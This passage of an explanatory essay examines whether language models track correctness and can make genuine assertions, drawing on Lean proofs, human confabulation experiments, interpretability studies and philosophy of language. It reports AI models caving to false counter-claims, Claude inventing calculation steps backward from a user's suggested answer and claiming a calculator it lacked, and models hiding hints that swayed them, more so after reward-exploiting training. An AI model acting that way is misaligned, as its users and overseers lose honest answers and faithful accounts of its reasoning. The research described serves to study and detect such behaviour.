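The strongest performances on the other side are in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step.

Lean requires the author of a proof to spell out every step. A small core program accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results. To prove that 91 is not prime, for example, a person or a language model could give Lean the factors 7 and 13, and Lean would multiply them. If they gave it 7 and 12, Lean would reject the proof, however confidently or persuasively they argued for it.

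This makes a Lean proof unusually easy to verify independently, because anyone with the file can rerun the check without trusting OpenAI or its model. But the check covers only the steps of the proof, not whether the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. A mistake in a definition can turn a hard theorem into a trivial one. If somebody defined "prime" so that no number was prime, Lean would accept a very short proof that 91 isn't prime, and another that 7 isn't. A person who understands the theorem still has to read the formal statement to check that it matches.

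The manuscripts without Lean proofs lack even this protection. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that the release includes a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI says that results without formal proofs could contain errors. Independent verification of those results means having mathematicians outside the company work through the arguments.

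### Whose sensitivity is it?

A model can also use Lean while writing a proof. If Lean rejects a step, the model tries something else, until the whole proof passes. The model and Lean together are extremely sensitive to whether a proof is valid, but it is less clear how much of this sensitivity belongs to the model.

Lean's checking alone can't explain how a model finds long proofs. If someone typed at random and Lean rejected everything that wasn't a valid proof, any proof that got through would be correct, but a long one would almost never turn up. Suppose, for illustration, that a proof has 50 steps, with 20 valid moves available at each step. There are then 20⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, possible sequences, and most of them lead nowhere. Lean rejects invalid moves but not useless valid ones, so if a model finds the proof after a reasonable number of attempts, it must be choosing moves far better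 than chance would.

That shows skill at finding proofs, but the test is whether the model would withdraw a step because the step is wrong or only because Lean has rejected it. Researchers could find out by taking Lean away and showing the model a mixture of sound proofs and proofs with a planted error. They could also connect the model to a faulty version of Lean that sometimes rejects valid steps. A model sensitive to correctness would sometimes respond that the checker was wrong, while one sensitive only to the checker's verdicts would keep rewriting valid steps until the checker accepted them.

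A defender of the test might say that this standard is too high, because human mathematicians also rely on colleagues, referees and now Lean to catch their mistakes. The model and Lean could pass the test together, just as the whole Chinese room might understand Chinese although the man inside doesn't. This reply is reasonable for the validity of the steps. It works less well for what the theorem is about, because Lean would accept the proof about the badly defined "prime", so a person has to say what a prime number is supposed to be if the model can't.

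### Training on checked answers

Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check. The program doesn't reward politeness, so this training should avoid the deference that human ratings can encourage. It may also teach a model to look for its own mistakes, because catching them before it finishes makes a correct answer more likely.

However, the program often checks only the final answer. A pupil who makes two mistakes that cancel out may still write 125, and such a checker would reward her as much as Ruth. Lean is stricter because it rejects any proof with an invalid step. But even a model trained with Lean may have had little practice with people who object, so it could be good at finding errors in proofs and still give in to an insistent user.

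The evidence so far is mixed. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* found that reasoning step by step protected models' correct answers more than their incorrect ones, as expected if reasoning made them more sensitive to correctness. But *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* found that o3, a strong reasoning model from OpenAI, switched from correct to incorrect judgements in 18 per cent of trials with false counter-claims. Neither result isolates the effect of training models on checked answers.

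Comparing the same model at different stages of its training would be more informative. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes how to do this. At each stage, researchers ask the same questions with and without a suggested answer, and measure how far the suggestion shifts the model's probabilities towards that answer. This can reveal growing or shrinking deference even when the final answer stays the same. If a stage of training on checked answers made the model less responsive to wrong suggestions but no less responsive to right ones, that would be good evidence that the training had instilled some sensitivity to correctness.

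It wouldn't matter that the sensitivity came from a program's verdicts, provided the model kept it on new problems without a checker. Ruth also needed her teacher to mark her sums before she could find the mistakes herself.

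## People and language models that misdescribe how they reached an answer

Someone can be good at finding her own mistakes and still give a false account of how she reached an answer. Suppose Ruth's teacher asks her to add 36 and 59. Ruth notices that 59 is nearly 60, so she adds 60 to 36 and takes away 1. When the teacher asks how she got 95, she says that 6 and 9 make 15, so you write 5 and carry 1. She believes what she says, because she did the sum quickly and has explained the carrying method dozens of times in class.

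Ruth gives a good reason to think that 95 is correct, but she didn't reach 95 that way. The test requires an agent to explain an act by saying what it means or how they arrived at it, so it isn't clear whether Ruth has passed. If a false account counted as a failure, many people would fail.

### Reasons for choosing the other face

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. Three of these times, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph of the other woman instead.

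Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 cases, or 13 per cent. Some had two or five seconds to look at each pair, but even people with unlimited time and quite different faces noticed no more than 27 per cent of the switches. The researchers questioned everyone afterwards, then explained the trick and let anyone who had suspected it pick out the switched photographs. Including these later detections, participants noticed at most 26 per cent of the switches overall. Before learning about the trick, 84 per cent of those who had noticed nothing said that they would have noticed such a switch, and many participants were surprised when they were told.

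Some of the reasons they gave can't have been the real ones. In the researchers' example, someone who chose a blonde woman says they chose her for her dark hair, which only the woman in the new photograph has. Other reasons clearly came from the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Many reasons, such as a nice face, would have fitted either woman.

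The researchers also collected reasons for choices they hadn't interfered with. Independent raters who didn't know which reasons were which found no difference between the two sets in emotion, detail or confidence. People often judge whether someone is giving their real reason by how confident and detailed they sound, but neither would have helped a listener tell the two sets apart in this experiment.

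The experiment by Johansson and colleagues doesn't show that people usually invent their reasons, though the researchers mention this as a radical reading of their results. A choice between two strangers' faces matters little, and people may have no definite reasons for it. The researchers also have no doubt that most participants would have spotted the switches if they had known to look for them. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall 2010) reports a similar effect with food and drink. People chose between two jams or two teas, then sampled their choice again and explained it. They detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

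### Guessing at one's own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected many cases of people misreporting what influenced them. In one of their own experiments, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

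In an older experiment, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When they got stuck, he casually set one of the cords swinging as he walked past. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. But even under persistent questioning about how they found the solution, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. One participant, a psychology professor, said he got the idea by picturing monkeys swinging from trees.

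Some people also saw Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which didn't help anyone solve the problem. Everyone who saw this before the useful hint said that the twirling had helped them and the swinging hadn't. This makes it doubtful that even the people who correctly mentioned the swinging cord had observed its effect on their thinking, since they may just have guessed right.

Nisbett and Wilson think people usually explain themselves by judging whether something is the sort of thing that would affect a person, rather than by remembering how it affected them. In another experiment, students who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" together were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, such word pairs raised the frequency of the intended answer from 10 to 20 per cent. When asked why they had said "Tide", the students talked about the box or what their mothers bought.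 These explanations are sensible, and some may have been true.

The experimenters deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, so the results don't show how often people are wrong in general. But they were not good at finding them, because their predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. This fits their theory, since experimenters and participants presumably share the same ideas about what influences people. Critics later objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of the statistical tests were unsuitable. Even if the critics are right, the stockings result is hard to explain if people simply observe why they choose things.

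### A good reason and the reason someone acted on

One response to these experiments is that an invented explanation is no evidence of sensitivity to correctness conditions. If the reason someone gives had nothing to do with their answer, they could presumably have given a reason for a different answer just as easily, so the explanation shows only that they are good at producing reasons.

The opposing view is that a justification only has to show that a claim is correct, not what caused someone to make it. Nisbett and Wilson quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who said that an important idea about the functions he was studying came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, though nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to lead to it. A proof of the idea doesn't have to mention the omnibus. On this view, requiring people to know the causes of their answers would also absurdly imply that the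 shoppers meant nothing by "best quality".

Each side is partly right, because having a reason is different from acting on it. Tom copied "No" from Nora's paper when the exam asked whether 91 is prime. Suppose on the way home he remembers what a prime number is and works out that 91 is 7 times 13. He now has a good reason for his answer, but that isn't why he wrote it. If the teacher asks why 91 isn't prime, he should mention 7 and 13, but if she asks why he wrote "No", he should say he copied it from Nora.

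Tom's new reason can still affect what he does next. If he found a mistake in the multiplication, he would start to doubt his answer, and if he had worked out that 91 *was* prime, he would want to change it. So a reason that played no part in producing an answer can later become the reason for keeping it. This matters because the test is about what an agent would do on learning that an answer is wrong. But if Tom would have defended "Yes" just as readily had he copied that instead, his defence of "No" would show nothing about whether he was sensitive to the facts about 91.

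An examiner can therefore ask two things about a justification, whether or not it describes how the agent reached the answer:

1. Would the agent have defended a different answer just as readily?
2. Would the agent reconsider the answer if the justification turned out to be bad?

Many people in the face experiment defended a choice they hadn't made, so their reasons were poor evidence of what had attracted them. But they still meant something by "dark hair", and would presumably have taken it back if someone had pointed out that the woman was blonde. The shoppers would presumably also have withdrawn "best quality" on learning that the stockings were identical. These experiments cast doubt on people's knowledge of their own reasons, and on fluent explanations as evidence of how they chose, but not on whether what they said had content.

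The program MYCIN could report exactly which rules it had applied. If the content of those rules was derived, then an accurate account of one's own steps isn't enough for content either. The test would be better if it treated an agent's account of "how S reached it" as useful evidence rather than a requirement for every agent.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe a language model doing much the same as Ruth, with the same sum. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, for 36 + 59 in one word, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, it said that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens. They traced what happened inside the model and found that it had used a different method.

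The difficulty with tracing a neural network is that each of its units usually does many unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore worked through a stand-in, as follows:

1. They trained a second network to imitate large parts of the first one, using 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.
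2. For a particular question, they calculated how strongly each active feature promoted or suppressed other features and the final answer. They removed the weak connections and grouped similar features together. The result is an attribution graph, a map of the steps that seem to lead to the answer.
3. They went back to the original model, suppressed or replaced some of the features, and checked whether its answers changed as the map predicted.

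A simpler example shows how the last step works. Given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude completes it with "Austin". The map showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, Claude said "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model really does go through Texas to get from Dallas to Austin. (The map also showed a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin.)

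For 36 + 59, the map showed two parallel pathways. One estimated the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other found the last digit by using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model had memorised the sums of single digits, as many people do, but the map showed nothing that corresponded to carrying a 1.

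Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model misdescribes how it adds because it learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, mostly written by people. It learned to add through adjustments to its parameters that made correct answers more likely, and nothing required its explanations to match how it adds. Nisbett and Wilson say something similar about people, who they think explain an answer by thinking of how someone would normally reach it.

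Claude's explanation is still a good reason to think that 95 is correct. The answer also seems to depend on the right things, because both pathways start from the numbers in the question. The researchers found the last-digit feature active in other contexts too, including a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it helped the model work out that the volume appeared in 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as it should if the feature adds the last digits. So this study is evidence that Claude doesn't know how it adds, but hardly any evidence that it is insensitive to what the sum is.

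This doesn't show whether Claude's explanation would influence its answer at all. To find out, researchers could replace its 95 with 85 and ask how it got 85. If Claude worked through the carrying method, got 95 and withdrew 85, the method would be a reason it could use. If it claimed to have carried the 1 and got 85, the explanation would be worth very little.

The tracing method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to write about the successes. The stand-in network reproduces the original imperfectly, so the method may miss some steps. Claude could have carried the 1 somewhere the researchers couldn't see, although the two pathways they found are enough to produce the answer without it. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper that introduces the method, also applies it to a much smaller,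 18-layer model. These studies don't show how often models misdescribe their own steps.

### Working back from the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a worse kind of false explanation when it had to calculate the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do directly. Language models often write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In one of these, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in the map and think Claude was probably guessing.

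In another version, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude had to find the cosine and then multiply it by 5. The map showed that Claude divided 4 by 5, wrote down 0.8 as the cosine, and multiplied by 5 to get 4. It presented this as a calculation confirming the user's answer.

The researchers then changed the answer that the user suggested. Claude's working changed too, and consistently ended at the new answer. When they changed the suggested answer to a problem that Claude could solve, which involved the square root of 0.64, Claude always reached the correct answer, though it sometimes hesitated on the way.

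Claude would have defended a different answer for the cosine just as readily, so its working was no evidence that the answer was right. This is much more damaging than the mistake about carrying. Claude misdescribed its steps in both cases, but only its cosine answer was insensitive to what was correct. A user who saw only the two replies might well have trusted the cosine answer more, since it came with a calculation.

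The contrast with 0.64 also shows that this insensitivity is limited to particular problems. The method couldn't explain why Claude used the user's suggestion, because it doesn't trace how the model selects which earlier words to use.

### Hints that models don't mention

Researchers can't trace thousands of answers this way, so they often test whether a model mentions something that influenced it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical procedure. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that a Stanford professor favours a different option, picked at random. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

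Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran an experiment of this kind on 12 open-weight models that had been further trained to write out long chains of thought. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six kinds of hint. Some hints gave a user's opinion, for example, and others hid the answer in data attached to the question. Hints changed the answer 10,276 times. The rate at which models acknowledged this ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate depended less on a model's size than on its family and training.

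According to Young, Anthropic had earlier found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives the 25 per cent figure for only some types of hint. Training may lower these rates. Young reports that when Anthropic's researchers rewarded models in a way that encouraged them to exploit hints, the models mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

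These percentages are less exact than they look, because it is often debatable whether a model has acknowledged a hint. Young compared three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to a user's opinion, some of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

A keyword search also found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' chains of thought but only about 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise that a hint influenced them but systematically suppress this when they reply. That may go too far, because a final answer is often short and leaves out most of the reasoning, and a keyword search can't easily distinguish "the professor is right" from "I'll ignore the professor". Still, anyone who reads only the final answer usually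 won't find out about the hint.

If a model's reasoning omits a hint that influenced its answer, that is a serious problem for people who read the reasoning to find out what is influencing the model, but it is less clear what the omission shows about sensitivity to correctness conditions. A professor's opinion is a good reason to reconsider an answer, unless you know that the option attributed to the professor was picked at random. The model might reconsider, find a sound argument for that option, and leave the professor out of its explanation, as Tom might leave Nora out when explaining why 91 isn't prime. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* likewise argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

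Whether the omission matters depends on which answer was right. If the model's first answer was wrong, the hint may have helped it see why another option was better. If the first answer was right, the professor's option must be wrong, and the model has argued for a false answer that it had just rejected. That is strong evidence against sensitivity, even if the model says that it is following the professor.

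So the rate at which models mention hints isn't the best measure for the test. Researchers could give a model the same question several times, hinting at a different option each time. If it found a convincing-sounding argument for each option, its arguments would be worthless as evidence, whether or not it mentioned the hints. If it argued only for the right option, its failure to mention the hints would matter much less.

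### Noticing a planted thought

Some of a model's statements about itself may be accurate. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing a model's internal activity and asking whether it noticed. Lindsey says that a description of an internal state shows introspective awareness if it meets four conditions:

1. The description is accurate.
2. It depends on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
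3. This dependence is internal, and doesn't come from the model reading what it has already written.
4. The model has registered the state before describing it, and isn't just blurting out a word that the state makes likely.

The second condition is that what a model says about itself must be sensitive to correctness conditions. Claude's explanation of how it did a sum, "I added the ones and carried the 1", apparently fails this condition, because Claude would probably have said the same thing however it had done the sum.

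To inject a thought, Lindsey recorded the activity that a word such as "dust" produced in a model and subtracted the average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts, added the recorded pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected one. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the word about 20 per cent of the time. A response counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own reply. In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, the model said it had detected nothing and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

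Claude missed most of the injections, but its positive reports were informative. It never claimed to notice a thought in 100 trials without an injection, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3 per cent. A correct report in a trial with an injection is then at least six or seven times as likely as a false alarm in a trial without one. The injections didn't make Claude say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain its reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) includes a similar check by telling the model in its prompt that half of the trials contain no injection.

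Claude did much worse when Lindsey just asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual. It said yes in 20 per cent of trials without an injection and 42 per cent with one, and only two of the 50 replies with an injection suggested that it had noticed what was injected. So a report from the same model can be good evidence or almost none, depending on the question. Lindsey also warns that the models may have invented much of what they added, such as how a thought felt.

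In another experiment, which resembles the one with the photographs, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and asked Claude about it. Claude said it was an accident. But if Lindsey had also planted the pattern for "bread" in Claude's activity before the word appeared, Claude accepted the word as its own. Claude was apparently checking whether it had been about to say the word, and not only whether the word made sense.

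Claude rejected a word it hadn't chosen, whereas most people in the face experiment accepted a photograph they hadn't chosen. This doesn't show that Claude knows its own choices better than people do, because "bread" was an obvious intrusion, while either photograph would have been a reasonable choice. A fairer comparison would replace Claude's answer with another it could easily have given.

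## Whether a chatbot can be answerable for "The capital of France is Paris"

Claude disowned the word "bread" as an accident after a researcher had put it into Claude's side of a conversation. Owning a claim takes more than having been about to make it. If Nora tells a classmate that the capital of France is Paris, he can ask how she knows, complain if she is wrong, and trust her less next time. She is answerable for the claim, meaning that others can properly demand reasons from her, criticize her and sanction her. Many philosophers think that a chatbot, a language model set up for conversation, can't be answerable for what it says. Some of them conclude that its words have no content of its own.

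In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton considers a chatbot that answers a question with "The capital of France is Paris". People rely on such replies to plan trips and answer quiz questions. The sentence supports the conclusion that Paris is in France and rules out Lyon as the capital. The chatbot also adjusts what it says if a user objects. Leighton thinks most people in the dispute accept these facts and disagree about what else a speaker needs.

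The sentence means the same thing in English whether it comes from a person, a chatbot or an atlas. The dispute is over whether the chatbot says anything by producing it. *Are language models rational?* points out that we can learn about the world from a dictionary, though it is doubtful that the dictionary knows anything.

### Fitting a rule and following it

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, summarises and extends an article that uses Brandom's philosophy to deny that language models understand language. On this view, the chatbot's answer fits the rules for using "capital", but the chatbot doesn't follow them. If a child says that the capital of France is Lyon, adults treat her as having made a claim that she must defend or withdraw. Training a language model, even with people rating its replies, only teaches it which words tend to follow which,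 so its answer only simulates an assertion. Sambrotta suggests calling such utterances "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of an assertion but commit nobody to anything.

The distinction matters because regularism equates correct use with regular use, which leaves no room for mistakes. The claim about training is less secure. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against a "redescription fallacy", the inference that a model does nothing but predict tokens because developers trained it to do that. Similarly, we can't tell whether people can do geometry from the fact that evolution shaped them to leave descendants.

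*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) also describes some evidence from inside the models. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns in two models' internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This result is hard to explain if the models register only which words go together, though it doesn't show that they follow norms.

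Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, use Brandom's theory to reach a conclusion much more favorable to language models. They think the theory describes these models well, because a model gets the meaning of a sentence from its relations to other sentences. They also think training supplies the norms. People judge which of two replies is better, and Arai and Tsugawa regard negative feedback as a form of sanction.

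The comparisons train a second network, the reward model, to give each reply a score *r*. For each pair, training tries to reduce this quantity:

L = −ln σ(r(preferred reply) − r(other reply)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose the reward model scores "Paris" two points above "Lyon". If the raters preferred "Paris", L is about 0.13. If they preferred "Lyon", L is about 2.13, and training pushes the scores in the other direction. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores.

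By Brandom's standards, this might well count as a sanction, since the people who beat intruders at the hut didn't need to be able to state their rule either. But the formula treats a reply that lost because it was false exactly like one that lost because it was curt, so the chatbot learns what raters prefer, which depends only partly on truth.

Arai and Tsugawa accept that correctness for a chatbot depends on people's feedback. They imagine replacing every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", and expect the model would then believe that apples are rainbow-colored. But if correctness depends on feedback, a chatbot whose raters always preferred "Lyon" would be correct to say "The capital of France is Lyon", and it seems better to say that the raters had taught it a mistake.

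### Insisting on one capital

Haugeland's complaint about artificial intelligence was that "computers don't give a damn" (quoted in Almotahari 2025, *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*). In later work, he explained why this would matter to content. A chess player who finds both her bishops on white squares early in a game insists that something has gone wrong, perhaps because somebody knocked the board, rather than concluding that bishops sometimes move to squares of the other colour. She then tries to put it right. Haugeland thinks she wouldn't be playing chess if she didn't care whether the pieces moved according to the rules.

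He thought claims about the world also depend on this kind of insistence. A thinker has standards for what is possible, refuses to accept results that violate them, and looks for the mistake. If the conflict persists, she may have to give up the standards themselves.

Suppose that one atlas gives Paris as the capital of France and another gives Lyon. A geographer who cares about the answer won't accept the conflict. She will look for a misprint, check whether the government has moved, and perhaps question her assumption that a country has only one capital. (Bolivia's constitution names Sucre as the capital, but the government sits in La Paz.) A chatbot can list the same checks if asked. On Haugeland's view, to be answerable for "The capital of France is Paris", it must also find the conflict unacceptable, whether or not anyone asks about it.

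The philosopher Jacob Browning builds on Haugeland. In AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Unmasking the Fake Minds of Large Language Models*, he takes from Immanuel Kant four conditions for thoughts to be about the world: basic concepts such as object and cause, a mind that obeys logic, rational principles about how the world fits together, and a unified self. Some of his evidence concerns physical common sense. One of his favourite examples is a model in a 2022 paper that suggested getting a couch onto a roof by inflating it. That example tells us little about current models, but the requirement of a unified self doesn't depend on such mistakes. According to the podcast's notes, making a claim requires a persistent self that takes responsibility for its beliefs.

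One reason to require a self is that a person has to resolve a contradiction only if they hold both sides of it. If Nora thinks the capital of France is Paris and a stranger thinks it is Lyon, they disagree, but neither has an inconsistency to remove. If Nora thinks both, she has to give one of them up.

It is unclear whether a chatbot's claims belong to the model or to a separate speaker in each conversation. A model might tell one user that the capital of France is Paris after another user, in a separate conversation, has talked it into saying Lyon. This is a contradiction if the model is the speaker, and a disagreement if each conversation has its own speaker. On a related question, *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trains models on statements about what they are, then tests whether a model counts an identical copy running elsewhere as itself and would accept that copy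 as a substitute. But to be one self, two copies would have to treat a conflict between their answers as something to resolve, not just describe themselves as one.

Browning allows for intermediate cases. He accepts that models understand language in the loose sense of being competent with it, and he mentions Haugeland's term "ersatz intentionality" for a derivative or deficient kind of intentionality.

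Tortoreto (2026), in *Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models*, also puts models in between. A chatbot's words go well beyond symbols on a map, because it produces new ones to suit the context, but their content is still derived. Tortoreto says that models lack "ownership of normative status", the standing of a subject who can be held answerable for its commitments. People's implicit beliefs resemble a model's states in many ways, since both are spread across a network, learned statistically and hidden from view, but people are answerable for their beliefs. Tortoreto attributes this gap to architecture rather than consciousness or biology, and thinks a system built differently could close it.

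### What a speaker has to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, ask whether AI systems can make assertions, which is a narrower question than whether their words have content. They require first that the system's outputs have the function of describing how things are, and second that the people or systems it interacts with be able to sanction it. A model trained only to continue text fails the first requirement, because its function is to produce likely text. Further training for correctness may give it a descriptive function.

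Williams and Bayne explain that being open to sanction involves three things:

1. Listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to this.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users notice which chatbots are unreliable, and people's ratings shape a chatbot's behaviour, so some chatbots may satisfy the first two conditions. Butlin and Viebahn think these chatbots fail the third. They compare them to a thermometer that has a button for reporting inaccurate readings. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself, but it still seems wrong to say that it asserts the temperature or that pressing the button punishes it. A system would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have something to lose.

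Almotahari reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. A cooperative speaker has what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to take the listener's goal in the conversation properly into account and act accordingly. If you ask me for the capital of France, I try to get the answer right for you. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. If a partner in a shared conversation has this respect for me, I owe it respect in return.
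2. I don't owe a chatbot this respect.
3. So a chatbot doesn't have it for me.
4. Making assertions requires the ability to speak with such respect.
5. So chatbots can't make assertions.

Almotahari supports the second step with a comparison. If I walk away while you are mid-sentence, I owe you an explanation or an apology, but I owe a chatbot nothing if I close the tab while it is replying. I can still learn from the chatbot that the capital of France is Paris, as I can learn the time from a clock.

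The comparison is less decisive than it looks. Many people close the chat window on a human customer-service agent without feeling they owe an apology, yet they don't conclude that the agent didn't care about getting the answer right. Almotahari also suggests that we may owe chatbots nothing because rudeness can't harm them or make them feel small. If that is the reason, the argument depends on whether a chatbot has welfare, as Butlin and Viebahn's third condition does, and welfare seems irrelevant to understanding the word "capital".

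### Partial speakers and parochial theories

Williams and Bayne think these objections show only that chatbots have some features of speakers in a limited form. When someone asks a toddler what she did today and she says "Zoo!", she may not meet every condition for assertion, but it would be odd to say she is doing nothing of the kind. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and apply the term to chatbots too, though they recognize differences between chatbots and toddlers. A chatbot comes much closer to grasping the norms of assertion, for example, but they think it plausible that toddlers are closer to full assertion overall.

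Sambrotta rejects the comparison because a toddler only partly grasps the norms that adults follow, while a model responds to a different kind of norm, about which words occur together. This would be a good reply if models responded only to word patterns, but the experiment by Marks and Tegmark and the better models' resistance to bad objections make that doubtful.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are more willing to count machines as speakers. Williams and Bayne report that Cappelen and Dever consider current theories of assertion "parochial" because these theories build in accidental features of human communication. Cappelen and Dever predict that a theory without these features would count some AI systems as saying things. They could treat having a reputation to lose as one of the accidental features. Williams and Bayne reply that someone would first have to develop this theory and show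 that it is better than the existing ones, which Cappelen and Dever don't attempt.

Another way to defend AI cognition is to argue from what a system knows to what it believes. *Are language models rational?* describes a simple version of this argument. Many models reliably give the right answer when asked for the capital of France, so it is natural to say that they know it, and anything that knows something has beliefs. But reliability alone doesn't show that a model knows anything, since a reliable dictionary gives its readers knowledge without having any itself. Unlike a dictionary, a model can use the fact that Paris is the capital to answer questions nobody has written down. That is a reason to treat the two differently, but not yet a reason to call the model answerable.

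### Theories that ask for something else

Some theories of content don't require a speaker to be able to justify, revise or answer for a claim. The philosopher Paul Grice held that what speakers mean depends on their intentions. If Nora means that the capital is Paris, she intends her classmate to believe it, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it partly because of that recognition. Someone who shouts "Fire!" because of a nervous tic has no such intentions and means nothing by it, even if everyone runs.

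If chatbots lack these intentions, they don't mean anything by "Paris" in Grice's sense. Leighton reports that Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye (2025) go further and argue that what language models produce is literally meaningless. Intentions do seem to matter here, because there is also a Paris in Texas. In one of Leighton's examples, a user asks what Paris is known for, the chatbot mentions the Eiffel Tower, and the user explains that he meant Paris, Texas. The user's intention settles which city he was asking about, but the chatbot seems to have nothing comparable that settles which city its answer was about.

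However, the rest of the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" rules out Paris, Texas, without help from anyone's intentions. Leighton notes that a two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" communicates well without the elaborate intentions Grice describes. Lacking an intention to communicate is also different from lacking intentionality.

Other theories explain what words mean by their history. Leighton counts the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod among those who take a more permissive view of language models without attributing intentions to communicate to them. One defence of such a view is that models inherit the meanings of the words they use. Gareth Evans thought that people who know a name's bearer, as Parisians know Paris, keep the name in use, and that others pick it up and refer to the same thing without ever having encountered it. According to Ruth Millikan, a form of words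 has a function because people keep reproducing it for what it does, such as giving hearers true beliefs. On either account, a model trained on people's sentences might use "Paris" with its ordinary meaning, even though it has never seen Paris and nobody can sanction it.

Almotahari discusses a similar argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that a model's words can refer because they belong to a chain of uses going back to the thing named. Almotahari objects that members of a linguistic community must be able to speak cooperatively, and that chatbots can't. But we can trace a word's history without knowing whether its latest user respects anyone, so the causal theory doesn't need this condition.

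Inherited meaning also does not guarantee truth. Poibeau points out in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that a model may refer successfully and still say something false. "The capital of France is Lyon" refers to France and Lyon just as well as a true sentence would.

Leighton separates the two issues with a distinction from Huw Price. A sentence can have a role in inference, as "The capital of France is Paris" plainly does when a chatbot produces it, and it can track how things are, as a fuel gauge does. A fuel gauge responds to the tank by itself, but if France moved its capital to Lyon, a map would stay wrong until somebody redrew it. A chatbot without access to recent news would be more like the map, while one that could search the web might correct itself. For Leighton, a sentence tracks the world if people are entitled to treat it that way within a practice of withdrawing claims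 when the evidence counts against them. Causal theorists and followers of Grice and Millikan may add further conditions.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, adds that people can answer differently for a bare language model and for a chatbot trained on feedback, as Butlin and Viebahn do. The table is about chatbots.

| Position | What it requires | Verdict on the chatbot's "The capital of France is Paris" |
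|---|---|---|
| The article that Sambrotta discusses | Following norms of inference and undertaking commitments | A simulated assertion, made without understanding |
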